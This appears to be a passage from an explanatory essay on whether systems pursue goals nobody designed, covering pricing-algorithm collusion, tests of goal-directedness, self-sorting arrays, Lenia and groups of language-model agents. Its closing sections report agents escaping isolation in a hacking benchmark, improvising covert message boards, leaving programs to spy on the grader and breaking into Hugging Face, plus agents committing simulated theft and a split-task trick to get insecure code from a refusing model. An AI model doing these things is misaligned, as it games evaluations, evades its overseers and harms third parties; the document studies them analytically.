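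The programs might have kept prices high merely because they had failed to learn how profitable it is to undercut a rival, not because they were defending those prices. To test this, the experimenters waited until the programs had settled, then forced one to cut its price for a single period and left the other to follow its learned rule. The other program cut its own price in the next period. Both prices then rose gradually, in most cases returning to their original levels within five to seven periods. In over 95 per cent of cases, the firm that had cut its price earned less over time than it would have without the cut.

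After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices below the forced level before raising them again. If prices were simply returning to their resting level, they wouldn't fall further first. Calvano and colleagues argue that this overshooting is hard to explain as a simple return to rest, but makes sense as a punishment that discourages price cuts.

They also used the finished tables to trace what would happen from each of the 225 situations. In 92 per cent of sessions, all of them led back to the same long-run prices. This is much better evidence than we have for the sorted frisbees or City-Swimmer's death, because they tested both the recovery from a disturbance and the full range of starting points. The long-run prices differed between sessions, depending on chance events during learning. As with the ants' choice of branch, early history helps determine which outcome the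 system later maintains.

Whether the end is undesigned depends on whose point of view one takes. Each firm's program was built to pursue profit, and high prices are a means to it. Keeping prices high is an end only for the pair, and appears in neither program. But the experimenters were looking for collusion and chose a setting in which it was possible. When they removed the programs' memory, so that neither could respond to a price cut, the profit gain was modest. When they gave future profit much less weight, with δ at 0.35, the gain dropped to 16 per cent, and the coarse grid of prices could account for most of that 16 per cent.

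### Time, realism and punishment

The most obvious objection is that the programs learn slowly. With typical settings, they took about 850,000 periods to settle. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need over 2,300 years, and one that changed them every minute would need about 19 months. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that the programs begin to raise their prices much earlier. The market would also have to stay fairly stable throughout. When the researchers let an extra firm enter and leave at random, the profit gain fell below 60 per cent, and the punishments became so mild that cutting prices paid off in a sizeable share of cases.

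It is also unclear whether real shops use programs like these. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most experiments on the subject use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that it is common in commercial pricing. It also cites work in which Q-learning programs did not collude if they kept experimenting at a high enough rate. Calvano and colleagues chose Q-learning partly because it is simple and popular among computer scientists, and they conceded that little is known about the software that firms actually use.

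A more basic dispute is whether the programs keep prices high by punishing price cuts. Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that firms maintain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts, but programs can also reach high prices without these rewards and punishments. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which programs explored too little to find the competitive price and stored too little information about the past to threaten punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning can arrive at what it calls naive collusion, in which firms charge the high price whatever has just happened. Under other conditions, Q-learning can instead arrive at strategies in which a single price cut permanently brings back competitive prices.

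In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues answered one version of this criticism by arguing that programs which explore at random learn genuine collusion, unlike some that explore mechanically. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (October 2026) reviews a more awkward result. Programs can produce the whole pattern, in which a price cut leads the rival to cut its price too, prices recover and the original cut is unprofitable, without following any real scheme of reward and punishment. Ruling this out requires checking every way in which either firm could depart from its strategy. Researchers have done so for a market with two prices, where each firm has only 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies. With 15 prices, the number of strategies has 265 digits.

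Whether the threat of punishment kept prices high matters a great deal to a competition authority, which wants to know why firms don't undercut each other. It matters less for deciding whether the pair of programs maintains a goal when disturbed. Either way, prices recovered after the forced cut because each program responded to what the other had just charged. The Amazon sellers' scripts also responded to each other, but nothing in their loop favoured one price level over another. On present evidence, the high prices in these simulated markets count as a goal nobody designed, but it is uncertain whether the same thing happens in real shops.

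### Language models that set prices

Language models could remove the objection about time, because they can follow instructions in ordinary language and don't need to start from a table of guesses. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) gives this as the reason researchers began to test them as pricing agents. It also mentions that competitors may be able to exploit Q-learning programs, another reason for a firm not to use them.

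*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which simulated firms run by language models sold several products. The firms had a lasting memory and instructions to seek profit, but could not communicate directly. They still divided the market without being told to, each concentrating on particular products. This lets a firm avoid competing on every product.

It is less clear how well such arrangements would survive outside the laboratory. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets. Real firms would use different models and private instructions, and would have different information. Two copies of one model may divide a market partly because they reason alike. An experimenter could run a close equivalent of a forced price cut by making one firm sell the other's product for a few rounds,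 then checking whether it withdrew once it was free to choose, and whether its rival had done anything to cause that.

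## Tests for whether a system pursues a goal

Researchers have proposed three kinds of test for whether a system pursues a goal. A *perturbation test* disturbs the system, or blocks its route, to see whether it still reaches the same end. Calvano and colleagues ran one when they forced a pricing program to cut its price. A *prediction test* checks whether a supposed goal predicts the system's behaviour better than random guesses or a list of reflexes do. An *adaptation test* changes the effects of the system's actions to see whether its behaviour changes to suit. The three tests often give different results, even for a thermostat.

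### Disturbing the system

Before running a perturbation test, the experimenter has to state the system's supposed goal, because otherwise one could call any outcome the goal afterwards. A blocked route is a harder test than a push, which even a marble in a bowl can recover from. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) uses an example from the psychologist William James, in which two magnets separated by a small piece of wood never go round it, whereas Romeo and Juliet soon find another way to meet when a wall separates them. A marble would fail this test too, since it would come to rest against a wall across the bowl.

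A system may also pass only because the experimenter happened to choose disturbances it can handle. An experimenter who moved Reinhardt and Miskin's microscopic robots nearer or farther without turning them would not discover that they fail when they face the wrong way. Passing also doesn't reveal the mechanism behind the behaviour. The confined cat in Dwarf Fortress seemed to pass even though it wasn't looking for a drink.

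### Comparing a goal with reflexes and with chance

Prediction tests turn Dennett's intentional stance into a measurement. If assuming that a system has a goal improves predictions of its behaviour, that is evidence that it has the goal, and the larger the improvement, the stronger the evidence.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, worked out one way to do this. They call a system a "device" if a list of reactions describes it better and an "agent" if a goal does. They start by giving the two equal odds, so that

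probability of an agent = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability that the goal-based descriptions give to the observed moves, and D is the probability that the lists of reactions give to them.

One test compared goal-based descriptions with lists of reactions, using a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The goal-based descriptions covered four goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for mistakes. Each list of reactions set the next move based only on the square ahead (six types) and the last move (four directions). That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ different lists, or about 280 trillion.

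When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the lists made its moves more than 200 million times as probable as the goals did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the goals made its moves about 940 times as probable as the lists did. In another run, it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest path took 36. The goals still made those moves nearly 100,000 times as probable as the lists did, because the balloon was so hard to reach.

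These results depend on which descriptions the researchers allowed. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The lists were much more probable if the goal had to stay the same throughout, but the goals were more probable once Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change. The lists were also more probable when the triangle turned at each wall. The only goals in the calculation were the four balloons, so it left out the goal of avoiding walls, which an observer might have suggested. The formula also only compares the two kinds of description, so it can strongly favour one even when both predict poorly. After 100 random moves, it gave a 92 per cent probability of a device, although both kinds of description had done slightly worse than giving each direction a probability of one quarter.

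Orseau and colleagues place a thermostat "on the knife edge", because the rule "start heating if the room is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". A system that only reacts can still be better described by a goal. Their example is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without looking ahead, which is much easier to describe as trying to win than by listing its numerical weights.

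MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare the goal with chance instead of with a list of reactions:

goal-directedness = average ln(probability under the best goal-based prediction) − average ln(probability under a random guess)

The averages cover the choices the system actually makes, and because ln is the natural logarithm, the result is in units called nats. A goal-based prediction doesn't assume that the system always chooses well. It gives each option a probability proportional to

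exp(β × expected value of the option)

where β represents how reliably the system picks the better option. If β is 0, all options are equally likely, and as β grows, the best option becomes almost certain. The measure uses whichever β fits the behaviour best.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse goes towards it 90 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best-fitting β is ln 3, about 1.1, which gives the correct direction a probability of 3 / (3 + 1/3) = 0.9. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.693, so the mouse's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats.

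A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a two-way choice, and one that found it half the time would score 0. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that a mouse that found it 80 per cent of the time would score only 0.19. Scores from separate choices add up, so after ten choices the mouse that finds the cheese 90 per cent of the time has about 3.7 nats. Its record is then typically about 40 times as probable if it is pursuing the cheese as if it is choosing at random.

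A mouse that went away from the cheese 90 per cent of the time would also score 0.37, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since they want to measure how unlikely it is that the result is an accident. Easy goals also provide less evidence than hard ones. In a simulated grid with a cliff, the best possible behaviour scored 37.8 when one square counted as the goal but only 16.8 when three did, because more ways of behaving would have reached the larger target. Similarly, City-Swimmer's deaths in Oblivion are weak evidence of a goal, because almost any routine with regular meals in town would end the same way.

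The score also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any program that always reacts the same way gets the maximum score if its supposed goal is to perform exactly the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over outcomes that exclude the actions, but the researcher still has to choose those outcomes. This concern also appears in the title of another paper, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025).

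The measure also does not always distinguish an end from a means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect one outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. The character in the bakery example can eat only by getting a loaf, so it scores at least as high for getting the loaf as for eating.

### Changing what actions do

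*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. In the paper's examples, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow very well, but it would do nothing different in a wider pipe. Kenton and colleagues object that the method of Orseau and colleagues, which considers only what a system actually does, could mistake the rock for an agent.

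Their main example is another mouse, this time on ice. It starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. It ends up on the side it chose 75 per cent of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. If the ice then changes so that the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time, these two probabilities swap. A mouse that is pursuing the cheese, and has had enough trials to notice the change, will start choosing left, while one that only has a habit of going right will keep choosing right.

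This kind of test can distinguish an end from a means. Suppose the experimenter gives the mouse the cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it had been choosing its position only to get the cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because it wouldn't adapt if its actions had a different effect. If somebody altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was too cold, making the room even colder. But designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They take the same view of most programs that learn by trial and error, because the learning process adapts to a new environment but the finished program generally doesn't.

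The test is hard to run because the experimenter has to choose the right variables, change the effects of actions as well as the state of the world, and give the system a chance to learn about each change. The proof that the method correctly identifies agents assumes that they respond perfectly. If two agents share a goal, the method treats them as one. MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, add that the answer can depend on how the researcher draws the diagram of causes. The same mouse counts as an agent in one version of the diagram but not in another, although the two are essentially the same model.

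*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if a system keeps doing well under enough different changes to its environment, a researcher can work out approximately what causes what in that environment from the system's choices. The system must therefore contain that information in some form. A thermostat has no such information, and a planner relies on information that somebody else wrote into it.

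### Where the tests disagree

The table applies the tests to systems from earlier sections. Several entries are inferences from the systems' rules, not results of experiments.

| System and supposed goal | Perturbation | Prediction | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat: a room near the set point | Passes | Beats chance, but ties with a reflex | Fails alone, passes together with its designers |
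| Heap-forming robots (Beckers and colleagues): one pile of pucks | Passes for small disturbances | The goal predicts the final pile, but the rules predict each movement | Fails |
| F.E.A.R. soldier: killing the player | Passes until he runs out of actions | The goal beats a short list of reflexes | Passes only for failures that the program records |
| Amazon pricing scripts: a particular price | Fails | Two multiplications predict the prices, so a goal adds nothing | Fails |
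| Pricing programs that have learned: high prices | Usually passes | The goal predicts the recovery, but the finished tables predict each price | Fails once learning has stopped |

The thermostat's results differ because it measures the temperature, which an open window affects, but can't detect a change in what the heater does. The heap-forming robots fail the adaptation test for the same reason. If the pucks had wheels and rolled apart whenever a robot let go, the robots would keep dropping them as before.

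The soldier falls between these cases. He finds another route when a door won't open, but programmers specified the effects of his actions in advance. If bullets began to heal the player, the soldier would presumably keep shooting, because his planner would still list a dead target as the effect of an attack.

Prediction gives mixed results as a test because the results depend on what someone wants to predict. Assuming that the robots are making a pile helps predict where the pucks will be tomorrow, but predicting which way a robot will turn in the next ten seconds requires knowing the rules it follows.

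The adaptation test is particularly hard to pass when nobody designed the end. Kenton and colleagues can count a thermostat as part of an agent because its designers wanted the room to be warm and would have changed the design to keep it so. Nobody would do the same for an end that no designer wanted. If Holland and Melhuish's robots had failed to sort the frisbees in the first run, nobody would have rebuilt them to do it. Of the systems in the table, only the pricing programs could plausibly pass the test for an end that isn't written into any program, and only while they are still learning. The other systems can at most reach an undesigned end reliably and recover when disturbed, which satisfies the definition of goal-directed behaviour used here but doesn't make them agents in Kenton and colleagues' sense.

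### Numbers that sort themselves

Zhang and colleagues looked for undesigned behaviour in a system too simple to contain hidden mechanisms. They were interested in how living tissue organises itself. For example, if an experimenter scrambles a tadpole's face, the features still move to the correct positions as the tadpole turns into a frog. The researchers used rows of numbers as a minimal model.

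A sorting program normally moves the numbers into order from outside. Zhang and colleagues instead let each number move itself, by one of three rules that they adapted from textbook methods:

- Bubble: swap with either neighbour if the two are in the wrong order.
- Insertion: if everything to the left is already in order, swap with the left neighbour if it is larger.
- Selection: aim for a target place, at first the far left. Swap with the number there if it is larger, or else move the target one place to the right.

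Rows of 100 elements sorted themselves completely under each rule. The rules were designed to produce this result, and the contested claims concern what happened during the sorting.

Zhang and colleagues added faulty elements, some of which never started a swap but could be moved by others, while the rest never moved. They then counted the elements in the final row that were smaller than their left neighbours, treating each as an error. Rows under the bubble rule ended with an average of 1.91 errors with one immovable element, 3.72 with two and 5.37 with three. Conventional versions of the methods made more errors, so they concluded that the self-sorting rows tolerated faults better.

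These averages arise because elements under the bubble rule can swap only with their neighbours. Nothing can pass an immovable element, so the numbers on each side of it sort separately. The largest number on the left ends up next to it, as does the smallest on the right. Both are usually in the wrong order relative to the immovable element, which makes about two errors. Averaging over random positions and values gives 1.90, 3.67 and 5.35 errors, very close to what the experiments found. The low count is a little misleading, because if the immovable element is in the middle, the row consists of two halves that each run from low to high, and many numbers are far from their proper places.

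Zhang and colleagues describe a kind of detour they call *delayed gratification*, in which a row becomes less ordered for a while and then more ordered than before. They measure order by the share of elements that are larger than their left neighbours. A random process would also lose order sometimes, so they checked whether the effect grew with the number of faulty elements. Their index compares each fall in order with the rise that follows it. With three faulty elements instead of none, the index rose from 0.24 to 0.37 under the bubble rule and from 1.10 to 1.19 under the insertion rule. It showed no clear trend under the selection rule. None of the rules refers to obstacles or includes a check on whether a move has helped.

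But a row can seem to take a detour even when nothing is in its way. In the row 2, 4, 1, 3, only the 1 is smaller than its left neighbour. Swapping the 4 and the 1 gives 2, 1, 4, 3. Now both the 1 and the 3 are smaller than their left neighbours, so the row looks less ordered, but two more swaps sort it.

Another standard measure of disorder counts every pair of numbers in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. The original row has three such pairs (2 and 1, 4 and 1, 4 and 3), and each swap removes one. Under the bubble and insertion rules, every swap exchanges two neighbours in the wrong order, so this count never rises, however many elements are faulty. The detours in these rows therefore appear only under the previous measure. The increase in the index still needs an explanation, but it isn't good evidence that the elements find their way round obstacles.

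The online notebook *Truth Bubbles*, a less formal source, applies the same approach to radix sort. It reports delayed gratification scores of 80 to 100 per cent and urges caution in interpreting them. Radix sort can order numbers by their last digit first, then by the next, so its rows can look badly out of order until the final pass.

Zhang and colleagues gave each element in a row one of two rules at random, and no element could detect which rule it or its neighbours followed. To measure clustering, they tracked the share of adjacent pairs that followed the same rule. This share rose from 0.5 at the start, then returned to 0.5 by the end because the final order depends only on the numbers. As a control, they repeated the experiment with two labels for the same rule.

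| Mixture | Highest share with different rules | Highest share in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The control matters because a fluctuating number will at some point rise above its average by chance. The clustering looks strong compared with 0.5, but it exceeds the control by between 0.04 and 0.12, a difference that Zhang and colleagues report as statistically significant.

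Differences in speed may explain most of the clustering. Rows under the selection rule needed about 1,100 swaps, against roughly 2,450 for bubble and 2,480 for insertion. Faster elements may reach their places first and stay grouped until the slower ones catch up. To test this, the researchers used rows in which each number from 1 to 10 appeared ten times, so that clusters could survive the sorting. The two mixtures that included selection ended with shares of 0.65 and 0.70. The mixture of bubble and insertion, which work at similar speeds, peaked at 0.63 early in the run.

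Zhang and colleagues accept that speed could explain the clustering, but still describe the elements as acting as though they had "a strong affinity for each other". An experimenter could check by breaking up a cluster halfway through, or by slowing the selection elements to the pace of the others. If the clusters then failed to form, differences in speed had produced them, and the elements had no tendency to seek out their own kind.

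In another experiment, one type of element sorted upwards and the other downwards. The rows all began about 50 per cent sorted and settled at 42.5, 73.7 or 38.3 per cent, depending on the mixture. None of these values is written into the rules, so they are perhaps better candidates for undesigned goals than the clusters, which disappear from ordinary rows. The researchers call these states equilibria but don't report whether a settled row returned to its value after a disturbance.

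A forum post by vladiim, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, relays an argument from Brett Hall's podcast against the whole approach. The argument is that treating each number as a separate agent replaces the original algorithm with a model of many interacting agents, in which emergent behaviour is to be expected. This is a fair objection to the claim that familiar sorting programs have hidden abilities. It is less of a problem for the experiments themselves, because Zhang and colleagues made the change deliberately and described it in full.

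In their paper, they also anticipate the complaint that they read goals into ordinary dynamics. "There is no magic here, of course", they write, since everything that happens follows from the rules. They argue that people may still need other concepts to predict such behaviour, and that underestimating a system's abilities has drawbacks, just as overestimating them does. They use "goal" in a minimal sense, for a target state that a system has some ability to reach despite obstacles. Sorting meets that standard, but it is a designed goal. They have shown that the clustering happens, but not that it recovers from interference.

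### Moving patterns in Lenia

Lenia is a family of simulated worlds that generalise Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a grid holds a number, and a rule repeatedly adjusts that number according to the cells around it. Some rules produce blobs that hold together and glide across the grid, although the rules refer only to cells. In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024) looked for blobs that also keep moving when they meet obstacles.

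Hamon and colleagues found these blobs with a program that searched for rules and starting patterns that produced the behaviour, and they used disturbances both to guide the search and to test the results. They therefore chose the goal of getting past obstacles, just as Gauci and colleagues chose the goal of gathering objects for their robots and had a computer choose the wheel speeds. But nobody specified how a blob should change shape or direction at an obstacle.

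A search of this kind can also select patterns that were merely lucky. Suppose a program tries 10,000 fragile patterns, each with a 1 in 10 chance of getting through any given obstacle course. About ten will survive three courses, but a fourth would destroy about nine of those. Patterns therefore need to be tested against disturbances that played no part in their selection. Hamon and colleagues report that their blobs coped with changes of scale, random updates and other disturbances that the search had not included. This is the best evidence in the paper, and the best answer to the suspicion that the search merely picked out lucky survivors.

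It is still unclear what goal the blobs would have. Getting past obstacles doesn't establish one, since a river gets past rocks without trying to reach the sea. An experimenter could test for a goal by turning a blob around in open space. If it swung back to its old heading, that heading could be its goal. If it carried on in the new direction, it would be restoring only its shape and motion. In the adaptation test, a blob would probably do no better than a thermostat, because its rule stays fixed. The search that produced the blob would adapt, since the program would select different rules for a different kind of obstacle.

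*Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, describes a version of Lenia that conserves mass. The total of the cells' values stays constant, so a blob cannot fade to nothing or grow without limit. That should reduce the amount of searching needed. If a blob in this version got past obstacles without anyone having selected it for that ability, it would be a stronger candidate for having a goal nobody designed than the blobs in the earlier study.

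## Groups of language-model agents

Nobody can read a language model the way they can read the short rule that Lenia's blobs follow, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training. A language-model agent is a language model with a task, some memory and tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs. Developers now often run many agents at once, so it matters whether a group can come to pursue a goal that nobody gave it.

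In some ways, these groups resemble the robots and insects of earlier sections. Each agent works from its own instructions and what it has read, the messages between agents can be very simple, and often no agent has a plan for the group. But a puck-pushing robot has no goal of its own, so a group goal can only come from the way the robots interact. A language-model agent starts with a task and with habits from its training, and it can write a plan and persuade others to follow it. If a hundred agents all do the same thing, they may have coordinated, or they may be copies of one model that would each have done it alone. The same uncertainty applies to the pricing agents that divided a market between them. Before attributing a behaviour to the group, an experimenter has to compare the group with the same agents working separately.

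### What a group may have that its members lack

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the capabilities and the goals that a group might gain. In its hypothetical example of a capability, one program plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules and a third works out how to make them. Together, they might design dangerous chemicals that none could design alone. The paper also cites an experiment that divided the writing of insecure code between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that doesn't. The pair succeeded 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for a single model. But people chose the experiment's goal and set up the division of labour.

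Hammond and colleagues rely on Dennett's intentional stance for their account of goals. They imagine moderation bots on a social network, each of which only increases engagement or filters out content that users dislike. Together, the bots might gradually shift the users' politics. By the definition used here, that shift would be a side effect rather than a goal unless the bots also moved opinion back after something had pushed it the other way. Hammond and colleagues call their discussion speculative, and it is the only section of their report without a case study. As of February 2025, they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

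Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, argue that researchers underestimate both the abilities and the risks of such groups because they study models one at a time. They say that a system has "functional agency" if it meets three conditions:

- It uses information from its environment to choose actions that serve some objective.
- It represents how its actions affect outcomes.
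- It changes its behaviour when that relationship changes, so that it keeps serving the objective.

Miehling and colleagues take the last condition, the adaptation test described earlier, from Kenton and colleagues. A thermostat meets only the first condition. A language model does somewhat better on all three, but in their view it represents correlation rather than cause. They think a group can do better than its members. Suppose one agent acts, another records the results, and a third rewrites the first one's instructions whenever the results get worse. The group then adapts to a change that the first agent may never detect.

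Miehling and colleagues define functional agency as freedom to choose the means to a goal. In the systems they describe, a person supplies the task at the start, so even if they are right, their argument shows only that the means can arise without design.

Tomašev and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general intelligence may first appear in a network of limited agents with complementary skills, rather than in a single model. This is mainly a claim about what the network could do, not about whether it would have goals of its own. An aircraft manufacturer can build an airliner that no employee could build alone, but that doesn't mean the company has aims its owners and managers lack.

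### Naming games and guessing games

Some experiments are simple enough to rule out a hidden plan. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery and colleagues had groups of agents, typically 24, play a naming game. In each round, two agents each picked a name from a list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they didn't. An agent could see only its own recent games, and its instructions did not mention a wider group. Even so, the groups settled on a single name.

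A small lead can grow quickly in a game like this. Suppose, as a simplification, that each agent picks whichever of two names its partners used more often in its last five games. If 55 per cent of choices are currently A, an agent has a 59 per cent chance of having seen mostly A and so choosing it. At 59 per cent, the chance rises to 67 per cent, and in later rounds to 80, 94 and over 99 per cent. The ants on the double bridge settle on one branch for much the same reason.

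A group's choice of name is sometimes due to bias rather than luck. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, those with no memory of earlier games already favoured the letter A, and the groups agreed on it. Ashery and colleagues also found groups that leaned towards one name although their members showed no preference at the start. This can happen if agents react unevenly to experience, for example by giving up one name after a mismatch more readily than the other. Testing each agent on its first move would not reveal such a bias.

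The researchers also added agents that always used a rival name. The convention survived small minorities of these agents, but a large enough minority could overturn it, and the size needed depended on the model. It is less clear whether the agreement counts as an undesigned goal, because the rules reward each agent for matching its partner. A shared name follows almost directly from that, much as a flock does from staying near one's neighbours. The bias towards a particular name is more clearly undesigned.

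*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested for coordination that no single agent could account for. Each agent guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not exchange messages and were told only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl measured *synergy*, which is information about what happens next that the agents carry together but not individually. For example, suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the group scores only when their choices differ. Predicting whether the group scores requires knowing both choices, because either one alone leaves the odds at 50:50.

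Groups without further instructions showed strong synergy over time but little useful alignment between agents. Synergy alone therefore doesn't show that agents are working as a team, since they all react to the same feedback. When Riedl gave the agents personas, they developed stable differences. When he also told them to think about what the others might do, which is close to asking them to coordinate, their guesses began to complement one another in a useful way.

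### Emergence AI's simulated worlds

In May 2026, the company Emergence AI publicised a longer experiment. The results are the vendor's own, and Desmarais reports them for the news outlet Euronews in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*. The company ran five simulated worlds for just over two weeks, with ten agents in each. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Agents had to earn energy to stay alive, and could also die if a council voted for it.

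| Model running the agents | Crimes | What happened to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 183 in four days | All died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Over 680 in 15 days | Crime was still rising at the end |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | All died within seven days |
| Claude | 0 | All survived |
| A mixture | 352 | Seven died, after which crime levelled off |

The Grok and Gemini worlds both had about 45 crimes a day, but Gemini's total was much higher because its agents had more time. The company focused most on the Claude agents, which committed no crimes in their own world but some in the mixed world. It called this "normative drift" and concluded that an agent's safety may depend on the agents around it.

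That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The account describes only one world for each condition, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. It is also inconsistent about which models the mixed world contained. A better test would place a single Claude agent among nine agents of another model, repeat this many times, and compare that agent's behaviour with that of a Claude agent among nine copies of itself. The experiment may show that agents influence one another, but nothing in the account suggests that any of the five worlds was pursuing a goal of its own.

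### The agents that found one another

An incident in July 2026 is a much more serious candidate. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each exercise gives an agent a practice program with a specified flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate each one from the internet and from the others. But about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 of these helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

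OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. On the same day METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. The investigators' claims about what an agent believed or wanted come largely from this text. The transcripts were too long to read in full, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise them. Some of the attacking agents ran the same model, though most ran an unreleased research model. METR warns that the summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

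The messages began as something close to stigmergy. In May, an agent in training needed a file it could not access and left a note asking for it in a shared software-package service. Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI found that agents in training had often written to shared systems only as a memory aid or a test, and that others who found these traces inferred that other agents were present.

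On 6 July, after a security problem, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the notes. Two days later, agents on the new run started a message board in a different way. About five hours after that, another agent, which didn't know of the first board, started a second one. It opened the board by asking for ideas about an exercise it had concluded was impossible. Within three hours, 53 agents had written more than a thousand posts there in total.

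This looks like recovery from a disturbance, since the agents lost their means of communication and found another. But the research model had been in training while the earlier notes existed, and OpenAI thinks it learned to improvise such channels during that training. Each agent may therefore have already had the habit. The recovery is good evidence of a stable tendency in the model, but weaker evidence of one in the group.

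The agents on the board soon developed conventions, as the groups in the naming game had. One agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, and nobody ever used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea because the main list of messages had grown too long to read comfortably. This one got replies, and by the next day other agents were copying the format. Agents also announced a "hold" when they wanted others to leave shared files alone, or asked for vetoes before a risky step. These conventions worked unevenly, and in one case an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead.

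Unlike a flock, the board also had leaders. The founder of the main board handed its notes to a newly started agent that had the same exercise and a much larger budget. While it was active, this successor sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to it. Much of the group's behaviour therefore came from explicit plans that a member had written.

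### What they could do only together

An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can never see how the grading works. Some agents got round this by leaving behind small programs that reported to the board once grading began. A few worked, and one revealed the start of the command that ran the grader. An agent working alone could not have used that information, however capable, because it had already stopped. Nobody designed this group capability, which is a clear example of the kind Hammond and colleagues had described.

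METR judges that the board reached several other milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It also says it's hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July, when the investigated period ended, the agents had not found a general way to fool the grader, which most of them were looking for.

Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise. They did not submit these flags because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. According to METR, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

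This mistake is useful evidence about what the agents were doing. Someone who knew only how the test really worked would have expected them to stop on the first night. To predict several more days of work, one has to assume that they had the goal of passing the test and a false belief about what stood in the way. In this case, the intentional stance gives a better prediction than a description of the actual rewards. The mistake also spread to newcomers along with the board's useful discoveries, so having 1,200 agents instead of one did not help correct it.

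### Was the joint aim an end or a means?

METR used its analysis agents to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack on Hugging Face during the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
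| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI and METR also disagree about the agents' main motive. OpenAI says the agents wanted to find the solutions online, while METR thinks they mostly wanted to understand the grader and that many already considered their exercises impossible. On either account, the agents went to Hugging Face because they expected to find something there that would help them pass.

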